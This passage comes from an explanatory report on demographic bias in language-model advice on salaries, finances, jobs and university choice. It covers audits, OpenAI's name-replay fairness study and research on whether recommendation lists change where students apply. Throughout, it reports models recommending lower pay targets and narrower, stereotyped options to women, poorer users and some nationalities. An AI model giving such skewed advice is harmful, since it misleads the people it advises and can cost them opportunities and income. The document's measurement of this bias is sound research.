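Even the larger gaps, of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations depending on the model, would be hard for a user to notice. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be given a higher target than a randomly chosen woman about 54% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

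The models also gave men wider ranges to negotiate within. Claude's ranges averaged $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women. Some of this difference may come from men's higher targets, because a range of 20% either side of a larger salary covers more dollars.

### Parental leave for women, equity for men

Beyond salary, men and women got much the same suggestions in the open-ended answers about standard terms such as health and retirement benefits, but suggestions about less standard terms differed more. Answers to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options or other equity.

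In the second study, the models ranked 25 terms by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the difference for parental leave was almost the same. For equity and relocation assistance, the odds were about 1.6 times as great for men as for women. Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Moving one term up a ranking necessarily pushes another down, so these 24 differences are not separate biases.

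To test whether the pattern followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly respondents associated a term with caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. With only 25 terms, the confidence interval is wide (−0.86 to −0.45), but it excludes zero.

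None of the prompts mentioned children, caring responsibilities or what the candidate wanted. The models might still be predicting real preferences, since women may on average value flexibility more. But Born and colleagues cite evidence that men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms become more similar when people see the long-term cost in pay. A model that predicts what women usually choose would not give a woman that information.

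The researchers used only stereotypically White names, so the study doesn't show whether the gap is the same for Black or Hispanic women. All the prompts were in English and were about American jobs.

### Assumed wealth and financial advice in India

A model can make different assumptions about two people before it gives them any advice. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a way that partly separates these assumptions from the advice. The prompts gave each invented person's gender and details such as age, education and employment, but not their wealth. GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, savings and monthly income, give advice, and then estimate the same amounts after the advice.

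The table shows the total of the three amounts, in thousands of rupees, for the 702 pairs of profiles that included neither caste nor district.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 |
| Average after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20 |

Measured by averages, GPT-4o had assumed about 80% of the final gap between men and women before it gave any advice, and the women's total then grew faster in percentage terms, by 59% compared with 46% for men. Measured by medians, almost all of the gap appears after the advice, so for a typical profile GPT-4o assumed similar starting wealth for men and women but predicted a better result for men. A few very large estimates, mostly for older people, probably explain why the averages and medians differ. Average starting wealth was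 about 14,000 rupees at age 25 and 699,000 at age 70.

The text of the answers is better evidence of a shift in advice than predicted earnings are, because GPT-4o could give a man and a woman identical suggestions and still predict that the woman would earn less from following them. In one of Mahajan's examples, a man is advised to invest monthly in a mutual fund, while the matching woman is advised to use a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. In another, the man is advised to learn digital marketing, coding or data analysis, while the woman is advised to start with "basic literacy, numeracy, and digital skills".

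It is less clear how typical these examples are. A second language model judged more than 96% of the pairs to be biased, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its judgements. But it only compared answers to men with answers to women, never two answers to the same person, so there is no measure of how often it would mistake random variation for bias. A keyword count found much smaller differences. Risky assets such as shares came up in 53% of answers to men and 49% of answers to women, a gap that could be chance.

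When the prompts also named one of 777 districts, the average gap after advice fell from 123,300 rupees to 5,500. Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on gender when the prompt says where someone lives. However, age seems a better explanation than location, because everyone in the district version was 25, and the gap at that age was small even without a district. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap after advice was 5,000 rupees without a district and 10,000 with one.

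Caste also made a large difference. After advice, people from the Scheduled Castes, an official category of historically excluded groups, had an average total 114,000 rupees lower than people in the "General" category, who are outside the officially disadvantaged groups. Profiles with no stated caste had almost the same average total as General ones. In American university advice, results for profiles with no stated race were also close to those for the more privileged group.

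### Earlier studies of jobs and names

The first studies tested models that are now long out of date, but they show that results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA 65B to suggest jobs, with typical pay, for a friend who had been laid off in the United States and might have to return to a named country. The median pay of GPT-3.5's suggestions was about $30,000 when the country was Mexico and at least $85,000 for every other country. With two of the three prompt wordings, GPT-3.5 suggested software and engineering jobs in under 15% of its answers for Mexicans, compared with over 90% for the other nationalities.

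The same study also found that GPT-3.5 was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse and labouring work to men than to women in two of the three wordings, and that both models suggested assistant and administrative roles more often to women. GPT-3.5's pay estimates for men and women were almost equal, so an audit of pay alone would have missed the difference in jobs.

In the same study, when the prompt named no country, GPT-3.5's median pay was $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, far below the figures for most nationalities. But this baseline prompt also left out the whole passage about having to leave the United States, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naming a country.

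In the audit of 42 prompts under 40 names, Alejandro Salinas (not the Abel Salinas of the 2023 study) and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice about other people. In one prompt, the user wants to buy a bicycle and gives only the seller's name. GPT-4 suggested an average opening offer of $226 for names associated with White men, $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women. A low offer helps the user and hurts the seller, so the gap concerns third-person fairness.

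Their salary results were less uniform. When the prompt gave no experience, GPT-4 suggested offering male lawyers $83,218 and female lawyers $79,580. Mentioning experience widened that gap from about $3,600 to $5,200. The effect of race was less consistent. Without experience in the prompt, GPT-4 suggested about $1,300 more for software developers with Black names than for those with White names, and lawyers' offers hardly differed by race. With experience, the developers' gap disappeared and lawyers with White names were offered about $2,100 more. Including a previous salary or other relevant figure had a very different effect, which is discussed with the remedies.

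Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, used 320 first names and found that the direction of bias depended on the question. When asked to choose one of eight candidates, GPT-3.5 picked White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 70B did so in 26. When asked to suggest a salary for a single candidate with a full biography, the models usually offered women less than men. The gap averaged about 1% in the occupations where it was significant, compared with a real American gap averaging 13% across 16 occupations. The median offers to men and women were almost identical.

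### Why some studies find no bias, or the reverse

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave the same four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, several kinds of task. They first told each model that it was, for example, a woman or a migrant, then gave it a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities. When a user instead asked the model to mark an answer, all the significant differences favoured women, whose answers the models accepted more often even when those answers were wrong.

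Salary advice varied more with users' demographics than answers to knowledge questions did. Users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what starting salary to request for a job in Denver. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), when about 20 would be expected by chance. The suggestions were often substantially lower for women than for men, and mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates. Salary advice probably varied more because many starting salaries are reasonable, while a knowledge question has one right answer.

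The type of answer a model is asked for can also affect whether a study detects bias. Salinas and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which models matched CVs to job categories and showed no racial or gender bias. They suggest that its yes-or-no outcome was too coarse. A model that rates one candidate slightly lower may still accept both, but the salaries it suggests can reveal the difference.

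That doesn't explain the clearest reversal, which also involved salaries. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added a salary question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The question gave the job, location, education and experience, but not the user's gender or race. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men, and lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. The differences were in the hundreds of dollars.

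Kearney and colleagues used a whole conversation as the cue, rather than a name or a statement. They attribute the effect to the way people write, but men and women may also have discussed different subjects, which could have changed the salary. Their result is therefore better evidence about the combined effect of everything in a conversation than about gender alone. It also means that a gap favouring men in a name-based audit may not appear when the same model has only a user's earlier messages.

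Together, these studies suggest that models are most likely to recommend lower amounts for women when they must name a price and gender is explicit or clear from a name. When models choose between candidates, they more often favour women, as Gaebler and colleagues also found in their hiring audit. Like the salary task, course advice has many reasonable answers, but it has no equivalent of a price.

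### What carries over to study advice

The negotiation studies make it more plausible that gender still affects course advice, because two of the models they tested, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are newer than any in the Italian audit. The biases are also similar, since models prioritised caregiving for women in job negotiations and ranked high-empathy majors higher for female students. In the Indian audit, some of the differences were in advice about what to study.

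The size of these pay gaps can't be used to predict the size of gaps in course advice, such as how many engineering courses a model recommends. The $15,915 difference in Claude's salary targets also doesn't establish that Claude would be the most biased adviser for students. The candidates in the negotiation studies were 35 or 45, and a model might readily associate a woman of that age with parental leave without making the same association for a 17-year-old choosing a degree.

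Comparing graduates' pay also cannot replace comparing the courses themselves. If a researcher scored each recommended degree by what its graduates earn, a model that sent men to engineering and women to equally well-paid jobs in medicine would show no bias. In the same way, GPT-3.5's pay estimates did not reveal the difference in the jobs it suggested.

The Indian audit's method may be the most useful one to borrow. The models in *Where Should I Study?* may have suggested lower-ranked universities to poorer students because they assumed those students had weaker grades. To test this, a researcher could ask the model to estimate a student's grades before recommending universities. If the estimates differed by class, at least part of the bias would be in the assumed grades. If the estimates were the same but the recommended universities still differed, weaker assumed grades would be an unlikely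 explanation.

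## How common are these differences in real conversations?

Harmful stereotypes seem to be rare in ordinary chats, at least when only the user's name changes. In 2024, OpenAI tested its models on real ChatGPT requests, comparing pairs of answers to the same request under different names. Pairs that fitted a harmful stereotype outnumbered pairs that reversed it by fewer than one in every thousand pairs compared. But that average covers all kinds of requests, so it is weak evidence about advice on what to study.

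### Built prompts and ordinary chats

Audit prompts such as the Italian ones contain little besides the demographic cue. A real student may also mention grades or a budget, and may have discussed the decision with the chatbot before. Concrete facts usually reduce bias, so an audit with bare prompts may overstate the bias most students experience. Real chats can also contain cues that no auditor thought to test.

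The overall effect of a cue in real use depends on two quantities:

average effect = Σ P(x) × Δ(x)

Here *x* is a request, P(x) is how often people send it, and Δ(x) is how much the answer changes when only the cue changes. An audit estimates Δ for requests that the researcher chose. Estimating P requires a large record of what people ask, and the companies that run chatbots have the most complete records.

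### Replaying real messages under different names

Eloundou and colleagues worked at OpenAI and had a record of real ChatGPT conversations. They took the first message of a chat and sent it to the model again under different stored names, as if ChatGPT had remembered the name from an earlier conversation. The same request might get one answer for an Ashley and another for a Brian. A second language model then compared the two answers and judged whether the difference amounted to a harmful stereotype.

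OpenAI's study was the first large fairness evaluation to use real chats. It covered millions of interactions with six models, all since replaced, and sorted the requests into 66 tasks in nine domains, including education and employment. The names suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. There were too many answers for people to read, so the researchers used a model, which also meant they didn't have to look through users' private chats.

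Replaying only first messages makes the chatbot's answers easier to compare, because later messages respond to what it has already said and might make no sense after a different answer. However, the test leaves out the rest of the conversation, where a student may explain what they want or push back against a poor suggestion.

### The net rate of harmful stereotypes

The study reports the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed ones, so that chance differences cancel out. The ten-percentage-point gap in the earlier engineering example is one instance of this calculation.

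Suppose a certain kind of answer is stereotypically female. The model gives it to women with probability *p* and to men with probability *q*. A pair looks stereotyped when the woman gets this answer and the man doesn't, and reversed when the man gets it and the woman doesn't. The net rate is then

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

The term *pq* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves only the real difference between the groups.

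In the request for "ECE" projects, suppose the model interpreted ECE as early childhood education rather than engineering in 60% of its answers to a woman and 45% of its answers to a man (these percentages are invented). The stereotyped pattern would appear in 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) and the reverse in 18% (0.40 × 0.45), a net rate of 15%. In the real test, replacing "5" with "some" in the request removed the gap, which would make the net rate zero.

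An auditor who tested only one of these wordings would report either a clear bias or none, depending on the wording. Replaying real messages reduces this problem because it samples wordings in roughly the proportions in which people use them.

Measuring a small net rate also takes a very large sample. If 130 of 10,000 pairs look stereotyped and 122 look reversed, the net rate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%, but chance alone would typically move the difference between the two counts by about 16. Distinguishing a rate that small from zero would take around 160,000 pairs.

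### What OpenAI found

Averaged over all tasks and domains, the net rate was below 0.1%. It was higher for open-ended tasks with long answers, and OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the study, singles out requests to write a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest kind of model in the study, showed the most bias. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task, including those in education and employment. (Some of the six models were also tested before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that belongs with the remedies.)

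The study's other main result was that answer quality did not differ detectably between groups. This is reassuring for someone who wants help with an essay or a mathematics problem, but less informative for someone choosing a degree.

The education figures have a similar limitation. Many education requests are presumably about homework, where a fixed question leaves little room for a stereotype. Even if the rate for education as a whole were close to zero, names could still affect the answers when students ask which subject to choose.

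### How far to trust a model as the judge

A language model that grades stereotypes may have picked up some of them in training. On public chats, the model's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender and less often for race and ethnicity.

The subtraction makes it harder for a poor grader's mistakes to create a net bias where none exists. If a model treats men and women identically, either answer in a pair is equally likely to have gone to the woman. A grader that applies the same standard in both directions will then find as many reversed pairs as stereotyped ones, even if its judgement is poor.

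The grader's errors can hide a real difference. If the grader misses half of the stereotyped and reversed pairs, the measured net rate will be half the true one. The grader may not have recognised some racial stereotypes that people would have seen, so the low figure for race is weaker evidence of fairness than the low figure for gender.

### The figures OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI now includes a smaller version of this test in some of its *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's safety testing. In the version described in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the user opens the chat by giving a name, as in "Hi, I'm Ashley", and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rates the differences between answers to male and female names.

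The test uses more than 600 prompts to which GPT-4o mini had given biased answers unusually often. OpenAI describes them as ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides each model's score by ten to estimate the difference that users would normally encounter.

| Model | Published score | Score on the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0093 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.0072 | 0.072 |
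| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.0101 | 0.101 |

GPT-5.5 Instant, the newest of the three models, has the highest score, 40% above its predecessor's. But the confidence intervals overlap, and OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between the models, so the test can detect only large changes from one model to the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that the larger GPT-5.5 model did about as well as GPT-5.1 and that its score was within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes the same test with the same grader. Together, these reports suggest that gender bias on these prompts has changed little across the GPT-5 series.

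A score of 0.0101, read as a proportion of answers, is about 1%, or ten times the upper limit that OpenAI reported for 2024. This doesn't show that the models got worse, because the prompts are different, the user now types the name into the chat, and dividing by ten is a rough correction. The two sets of figures would roughly agree if the hard prompts produced a hundred times as much bias as ordinary requests, instead of ten.

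OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini did badly, so a later model will tend to look better than GPT-4o mini even if it is just as biased overall, since its own biases may show up on other requests. The test compares only male and female names, so a good score is not evidence about bias by race, nationality or class.

### Why a low average can hide biased study advice

Recent models scored around 0.1 on the 600 hard prompts, far above any of the overall results from 2024. These prompts are a selected set, and it is unclear how many concern education, but they show that an average can hide large bias concentrated in a small share of requests.

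Stereotyping could also be concentrated in study advice. If 2% of all requests were about what or where to study, and those requests had a net stereotype rate of 4% while all others had none, the overall rate would be 0.08%, still below the published ceiling. The limit of 1% per task rules out some higher rates, but each task also includes different kinds of requests. If one in ten requests for career advice were about which degree to take, a net rate of 8% among those would raise the rate for the whole task by only 0.8 percentage points.

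One response is to give more weight to requests where bias does more harm. *HALF* weights its results from 1 for mild harm to 3 for severe harm. Education and recommendation get more weight than general-purpose chatbots, which get the lowest weight on the grounds that users usually have other sources of information and understand the system's limitations. A student who asks ChatGPT where to apply is using a general-purpose chatbot to get a recommendation about education, so either weight could apply. Weighting alone also wouldn't solve the problem, because if study advice made up 1% of requests, tripling its weight would raise its share of the average to only about 3%.

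The design of the replay test may matter even more than the averaging. The two versions of a request differ only in the stored name. If an Italian student types *studentessa*, the word stays in her message when the researchers replay it under a man's name, so any effect it has cancels out in the comparison. The same is true if a student writes that she is the first in her family to go to university, or mentions a club that suggests her race. The net rate measures what a name adds to everything else the user has revealed, which may be much less than the total effect of the user's identity.

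OpenAI acknowledges that not all users share their names and that other information probably affects fairness too. Its study also focused on English conversations and common American names. In a language whose grammar already reveals the user's gender, a name may add little information, but the grammar itself could still change the advice a student gets.

The grader checks individual pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes, so it can miss shifts that audits of course advice measure across hundreds of lists. For example, a model might put engineering first for men and third for women in most of its answers. Few readers would call any one of those pairs a harmful stereotype, but an audit with a position-weighted score would easily detect the pattern.

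These findings do not show that study advice in real chats is badly biased. Students who describe their interests and grades may get much the same list whatever their names, as the undergraduates with full biographies did in the test by Hossain and colleagues. OpenAI's result is good evidence that a name alone seldom produces an obvious stereotype. No one has measured how often the rest of a conversation changes a list of courses.

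### Who can check the figures

OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own models and chose a grader it had also built. Outside researchers can repeat the method on public collections of chats, where OpenAI's team found the ECE request, but not on ChatGPT's private conversations, which the company could hardly release without exposing its users. Public collections are an imperfect substitute because people who know that others may read their chats might not discuss their grades, their family's income or their doubts about university.

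Outside researchers can measure how a name changes the answer to a particular question about degrees, but they can't tell how often students ask that question, what else students usually mention, or what the chatbot has stored about them. They also can't separate the results for study advice from a published average that covers other topics.

A company could publish more without releasing anyone's messages. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) urges providers of general-purpose models to disclose enough for outside researchers to study fairness. For questions about courses and universities, a useful start would be the net rate, the number of questions, and the separate rates of stereotyped and reversed pairs from which the net rate is calculated.

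The same paper distinguishes providers from *deployers*, which build someone else's model into their own products and services. A university that runs an admissions chatbot on a commercial model is a deployer. It has far fewer conversations than OpenAI, but nearly all of them are about studying. It could replay its applicants' questions under different names, and unrelated conversations would not dilute the result as they do ChatGPT's average. With a few thousand questions, it could detect a net rate of several per cent, but not one as small as 0.1%.

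## What harm can skewed recommendations do?

A skewed list can stereotype a group as soon as a student reads it. It can deprive students of a university place or a higher salary only if it changes where they apply, and none of the studies discussed here has measured whether a chatbot's skewed list does that. Experiments with letters, emails and admissions websites suggest that a list of suggestions alone usually has little effect on where students apply, but that information about their chances of admission can have a considerable effect.

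### Representational and allocational harm

Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm in 2017. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists, for example when a search engine returns insulting results about the group. *Allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources (such as loans) or opportunities (such as jobs) unfairly between groups, for example when a program rejects qualified women. A system can do either kind of harm without doing the other.

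In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues used the distinction between allocational and representational harm to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers found a stereotype and speculated about its later effects, such as on CV screening, without measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why, and to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right.

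Most audits of course advice meet only the first of these demands, because they describe how a model behaves, for example by reporting a lower STEM score for women. The auditor still has to explain whether the harm is the stereotype, the narrower choice or the lower pay that might follow, and whether it affects women, men or both.

### Four kinds of skewed list

If a chatbot suggests nursing to women and engineering to men with the same interests, it stereotypes men as well as women, because it treats caring work as unsuitable for men. Whether it does allocational harm depends on what the student would otherwise have chosen. A woman who would have become an engineer may lose income, while one who was choosing between nursing and a badly paid office job may earn more.

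A list of less selective universities for a poorer student may contain nothing demeaning, and she can't tell from it that a richer student got a different list. The likely harm is allocational, and it can occur even when the list is meant to save her money. Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching*, point out that highly selective American universities often cost low-income students less than other universities do, because they offer generous financial aid. These universities also spend more on teaching and have higher graduation rates. A student loses these benefits only if she had a realistic chance of admission.

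A model that never names a country's universities causes representational harm by definition, because its recommendations leave them out as if they did not exist. Students may also miss a nearby course they could afford, and the universities may lose applicants.

Suggesting a historically Black university to a student who never mentioned race is the hardest case to classify. The suggestion does representational harm if the student finds the assumption behind it insulting, or if it implies that all Black students want the same thing. It may also do allocational harm if it replaces a university that would have suited the student better.

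One list can do both kinds of harm. For example, a model might recommend five nursing courses at little-known universities to a young woman from a poor family and call them "practical". The explanation stereotypes her, and she may miss an opportunity because the list leaves out other courses. If a developer removed the patronising word, the model would still recommend the same five courses.

### The student still decides

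*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes allocational harm as the withholding of opportunities or resources. On a strict reading, a chatbot that suggests courses does not cause this harm as a bank's program for refusing loans does, because a student can ignore the suggestions and still apply anywhere.

Good advice can itself be considered a resource. Kantharuban and colleagues cite earlier work that counts the extra effort non-White users need to get a useful answer as allocational harm. But Blodgett and colleagues classified differences in how well a system works for different groups as representational harm. The label matters less than the effect on students, who can lose time and information before applying anywhere.

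Born and colleagues argue that AI can reproduce inequality by advising people who differ only in their demographics to pursue different opportunities. If this advice leads a woman not to apply for an engineering degree, she has no rejection to appeal, and admissions data will show only that few women applied.

A chatbot's omissions are probably more dangerous than its bad suggestions, at least for students who have nobody else to ask. A student is free to reject a suggestion she finds silly, but she can't consider an omitted course if she has never heard of it.

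The harm also depends on the advice a student would have got without a chatbot. Friends and relatives often recommend what people like them already do. Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life’s Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, asked whether ChatGPT could broaden the advice people get on decisions such as education. ChatGPT's advice tended to confirm the established choices of low-income groups and to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. A poorer student who hears the same advice from a chatbot as from her family is no worse off than before, but a richer student gains a second opinion, so the gap between them can widen.

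### Does a list change where students apply?

A skewed list affects a student's earnings only if it changes where they apply and then where they enrol, and the new place leads to different pay. Audits measure only the skew in the list. Evidence on the later steps comes from studies in which researchers gave older kinds of advice to some students and not to others.

A trial by the College Board, which runs the SAT, tested the closest match to a chatbot's list of colleges. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) studied 785,000 American students from low- and middle-income families. Some got a brochure with a "starter list" of twelve colleges chosen for them by an algorithm, of which six were ambitious, four realistic and two safe. Others got emails that led to a similar list on a website. The lists didn't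 change where students enrolled. The estimated effect on attendance at four-year colleges was zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points. About a third of the students had looked at the online material, so the result wasn't simply due to students ignoring it.

An earlier mailing by the economists Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner, which inspired this trial, did lead high-achieving poorer students to choose more selective colleges. It included application fee waivers, but some versions of the College Board's mailing did too. Chalkbeat (2019) reports that Hoxby does not consider the later trial a replication of hers.

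Contact from a single college has a small effect on students' choices. American colleges can buy students' contact details from the College Board, and when too many students meet a college's criteria, a random draw decides whose details it gets. Smith, Howell and Hurwitz (2020), in *The Impact of College Outreach on High Schoolers' College Choices*, used 1,068 of these draws. Students whose details went to a college were 0.1 percentage points more likely to send it their SAT scores, a sign that they were applying, and 0.02 percentage points more likely to enrol there. These were proportional increases of 23% and 22%. For Black, Hispanic and poorer students, the proportional increase in sending scores was larger, at over 40%. The college that made contact generally replaced another on the student's list, and the broad type of college that students attended did not change.

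Information about admission chances seems to have more influence. In Chile, students rank up to ten programmes on a national platform. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested personalised websites on nearly 30,000 applicants who opened them. Some applicants saw their estimated chances, with a warning if they risked getting no place. Among those whose first list would have left them without a place, the warnings raised the share who got one from 2.8% to about 4%. That result is of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but a nationwide version in 2023 had a larger effect.

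Another group in Chile saw four recommended subjects instead. Their applications and placements did not differ significantly from those of students who saw only general information. The education ministry did not allow the researchers to recommend particular programmes, so these recommendations were a weaker intervention than a chatbot that names a course and a university.

Information about past admissions can also discourage strong students from applying to colleges at their level. Naviance, a tool used in many American high schools, shows students the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from their own school. Tomkins and colleagues compared applications before and after 220 schools adopted it. Among the strongest quarter of students, the share who applied only to colleges below their level rose from 15% to 24%. The researchers suggest that students avoid colleges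 where their scores fall below the average for admitted students, even though many such applicants get in. Schools did not adopt Naviance at random, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for students' scores, grades and backgrounds.

A chatbot could do more harm by giving a poorer student a skewed estimate of her chances than by giving her a skewed list of recommendations. If it wrongly tells her that a selective university is out of reach, it gives her the kind of information that changed applications in both Chile and the United States.

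Choice of subject may be harder to influence than choice of university. *College Major Choice and Beliefs about Relative Performance* (Owen, 2022) describes an experiment with 5,700 undergraduates on introductory STEM courses. Telling students how their results compared with other students' greatly narrowed the gender gap in mistaken beliefs about performance but left their choice of courses and majors largely unchanged. These students were already at university, though, and a 17-year-old who hasn't applied yet may be more open to suggestions.

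It isn't clear how well these results apply to chatbots. Students ask a chatbot for help and can question its answers, which may make its advice more persuasive than a brochure they didn't ask for. Some American students told EAB that AI had led them to drop a college, but people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

Researchers have registered several trials that could give better evidence of how much a chatbot's advice influences students, which is needed to estimate the harm from a skewed list. *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* randomly assigns participants to a chatbot or to the Danish guidance website ug.dk. Monachou (2026), in *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications*, plans to vary whether recommendations emphasise location, personal goals or the chance of admission. Hertweck et al. (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, will test whether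 different information from a chatbot changes students' beliefs about their educational futures.

The last step has better support. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that where students first enrol can affect whether they graduate and what they earn. But attending one university instead of a similar one may make little difference to pay.

### What a small skew could add up to

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Suppose that:

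- 500,000 students from poorer families ask the same chatbot where to apply (assumed)
- the chatbot names a certain selective university in 30% of their lists and in 40% of lists for richer students with the same grades (assumed)
- seeing the university's name raises a student's chance of enrolling there by 0.02 percentage points, the effect of contact from a college in the study by Smith and colleagues (borrowed from another kind of advice)
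- a student who misses this university earns $3,000 a year less as a result (assumed)

The ten-point gap removes the university from 50,000 lists. Multiplying by 0.0002, the effect of seeing the name on enrolment, gives 10 students who enrol elsewhere and together lose $30,000 a year. The table varies only this effect, and the second and third values for it are assumptions.

| Effect of seeing the name on enrolment | Students who enrol elsewhere | Combined loss per year |
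|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | 10 | $30,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 500 | $1.5 million |
| 5 percentage points | 2,500 | $7.5 million |

The chatbot is equally biased in all three rows, so an audit of its lists would give the same result for each. The figure in the first row may be too low for a chatbot, because students in the outreach study had their details passed on about 28 times on average, and one more contact was easy to overlook. The third row would be surprising, given that the twelve-college list failed.

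The calculation covers one university. A model that skews its advice about many universities could affect more students, but multiplying the result by the number of universities would count some students more than once, since each student enrols at only one.

The combined loss is also not necessarily a loss to society. If the selective university fills all its places, other students get the places and the higher pay, and the skew moves money from poorer families to richer ones. Nobody gains if a student is put off from applying and the place stays empty, which might happen in Chile, where 20% of places in the national system remained unfilled.

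### Why average scores can miss who gets a place

When places are scarce, the difference between groups' average scores can be a poor guide to who gets in. Suppose a university uses a model to score eight applicants. The four richer ones score 9, 5, 5 and 5, and the four poorer ones all score 6. Both groups average 6, so comparing averages shows no bias. If there is one place, a richer applicant gets it. If there are five, all four poorer applicants get in and only one richer applicant does.

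Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how often this problem matters. They had ten open models, now outdated, score CVs and student essays, then simulated many rounds of selecting only the top scorers. They calculated how well each measure of bias predicted the gap in selection rates between groups, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect prediction.

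| Measure of bias | CV screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For CVs, the first two measures predicted almost nothing. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the CV scores were lopsided and had more extreme values, while the essay scores were more evenly spread. Auditors who used the usual measures to pick the fairest model would often have picked a more biased one.

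The *rank-biserial correlation* did much better. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, then subtracts the share of pairs that the first group loses from the share it wins. In the example with eight applicants, the poorer group wins 12 of the 16 pairs and loses 4, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in its favour. This result is a good guide when there are five places, but not when there is only one.

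The CV test also favoured the measure, because each round contained one candidate from each of eight groups. With two groups and one place, the gap in selection rates would equal the rank-biserial correlation by definition. The safest approach is to simulate the actual decision with the real number of places.

Scarcity can also bring out preferences that a test without it would miss. Before the main experiment in *Need or Reputation?*, the researchers gave each model a single request for a paper, dataset or CV, and every model approved it regardless of the requester's country. Regional preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people.

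Small drops in ranking can matter in advice as well as admissions. If a model recommends five courses, one that drops from second to third stays on the list, but one that drops from fifth to sixth disappears. An audit concerned with lost opportunities should therefore report how often each group is shown a course, alongside any average score.

### Universities and countries left out

A recommendation list has room for only some universities, and those left out may lose applicants. Naviance, for example, protects privacy by hiding admissions results for colleges that too few students from the same school have applied to. In *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale*, Mulhern (2021) found that students shifted their applications and attendance toward colleges whose results they could see. KQED reports that small or distant elite colleges often fall below the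 threshold, and quotes Tomkins's view that students might not think of a college missing from the display.

Skewed recommendations can reinforce themselves, even if no one judges a college to be worse. Suppose a tool hides any college that has had fewer than five applicants from a student's school (the threshold is invented). A college with four stays hidden, so few students at the school think of applying, and it is still hidden the next year.

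A chatbot could create a similar loop through its training data. If students follow its lists, the universities it names get more applicants, and more people write about them online. Websites may also publish guides that a chatbot wrote. Later models trained on this text would name the same universities more often. None of the studies discussed here has traced this loop for universities. The large amount that universities publish about themselves could weaken it, and so could web search, which lets a chatbot find courses its training data hardly mentioned.

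When one college gets onto a student's list, it usually displaces another, so one institution's loss is partly another's gain. The effect on countries is harder to predict. If a chatbot recommends only British universities to a Nigerian student, Nigeria could lose a graduate and the university fees. But many students can't afford to study abroad or can't get a visa, and for them the list is useless rather than harmful.

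### Does the law cover advice?

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on uses it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems intended to decide admission or assign students to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or can access, and detect cheating in tests. The list does not mention general advice about what or where to study, so it probably does not cover a student asking ChatGPT for course ideas at home.

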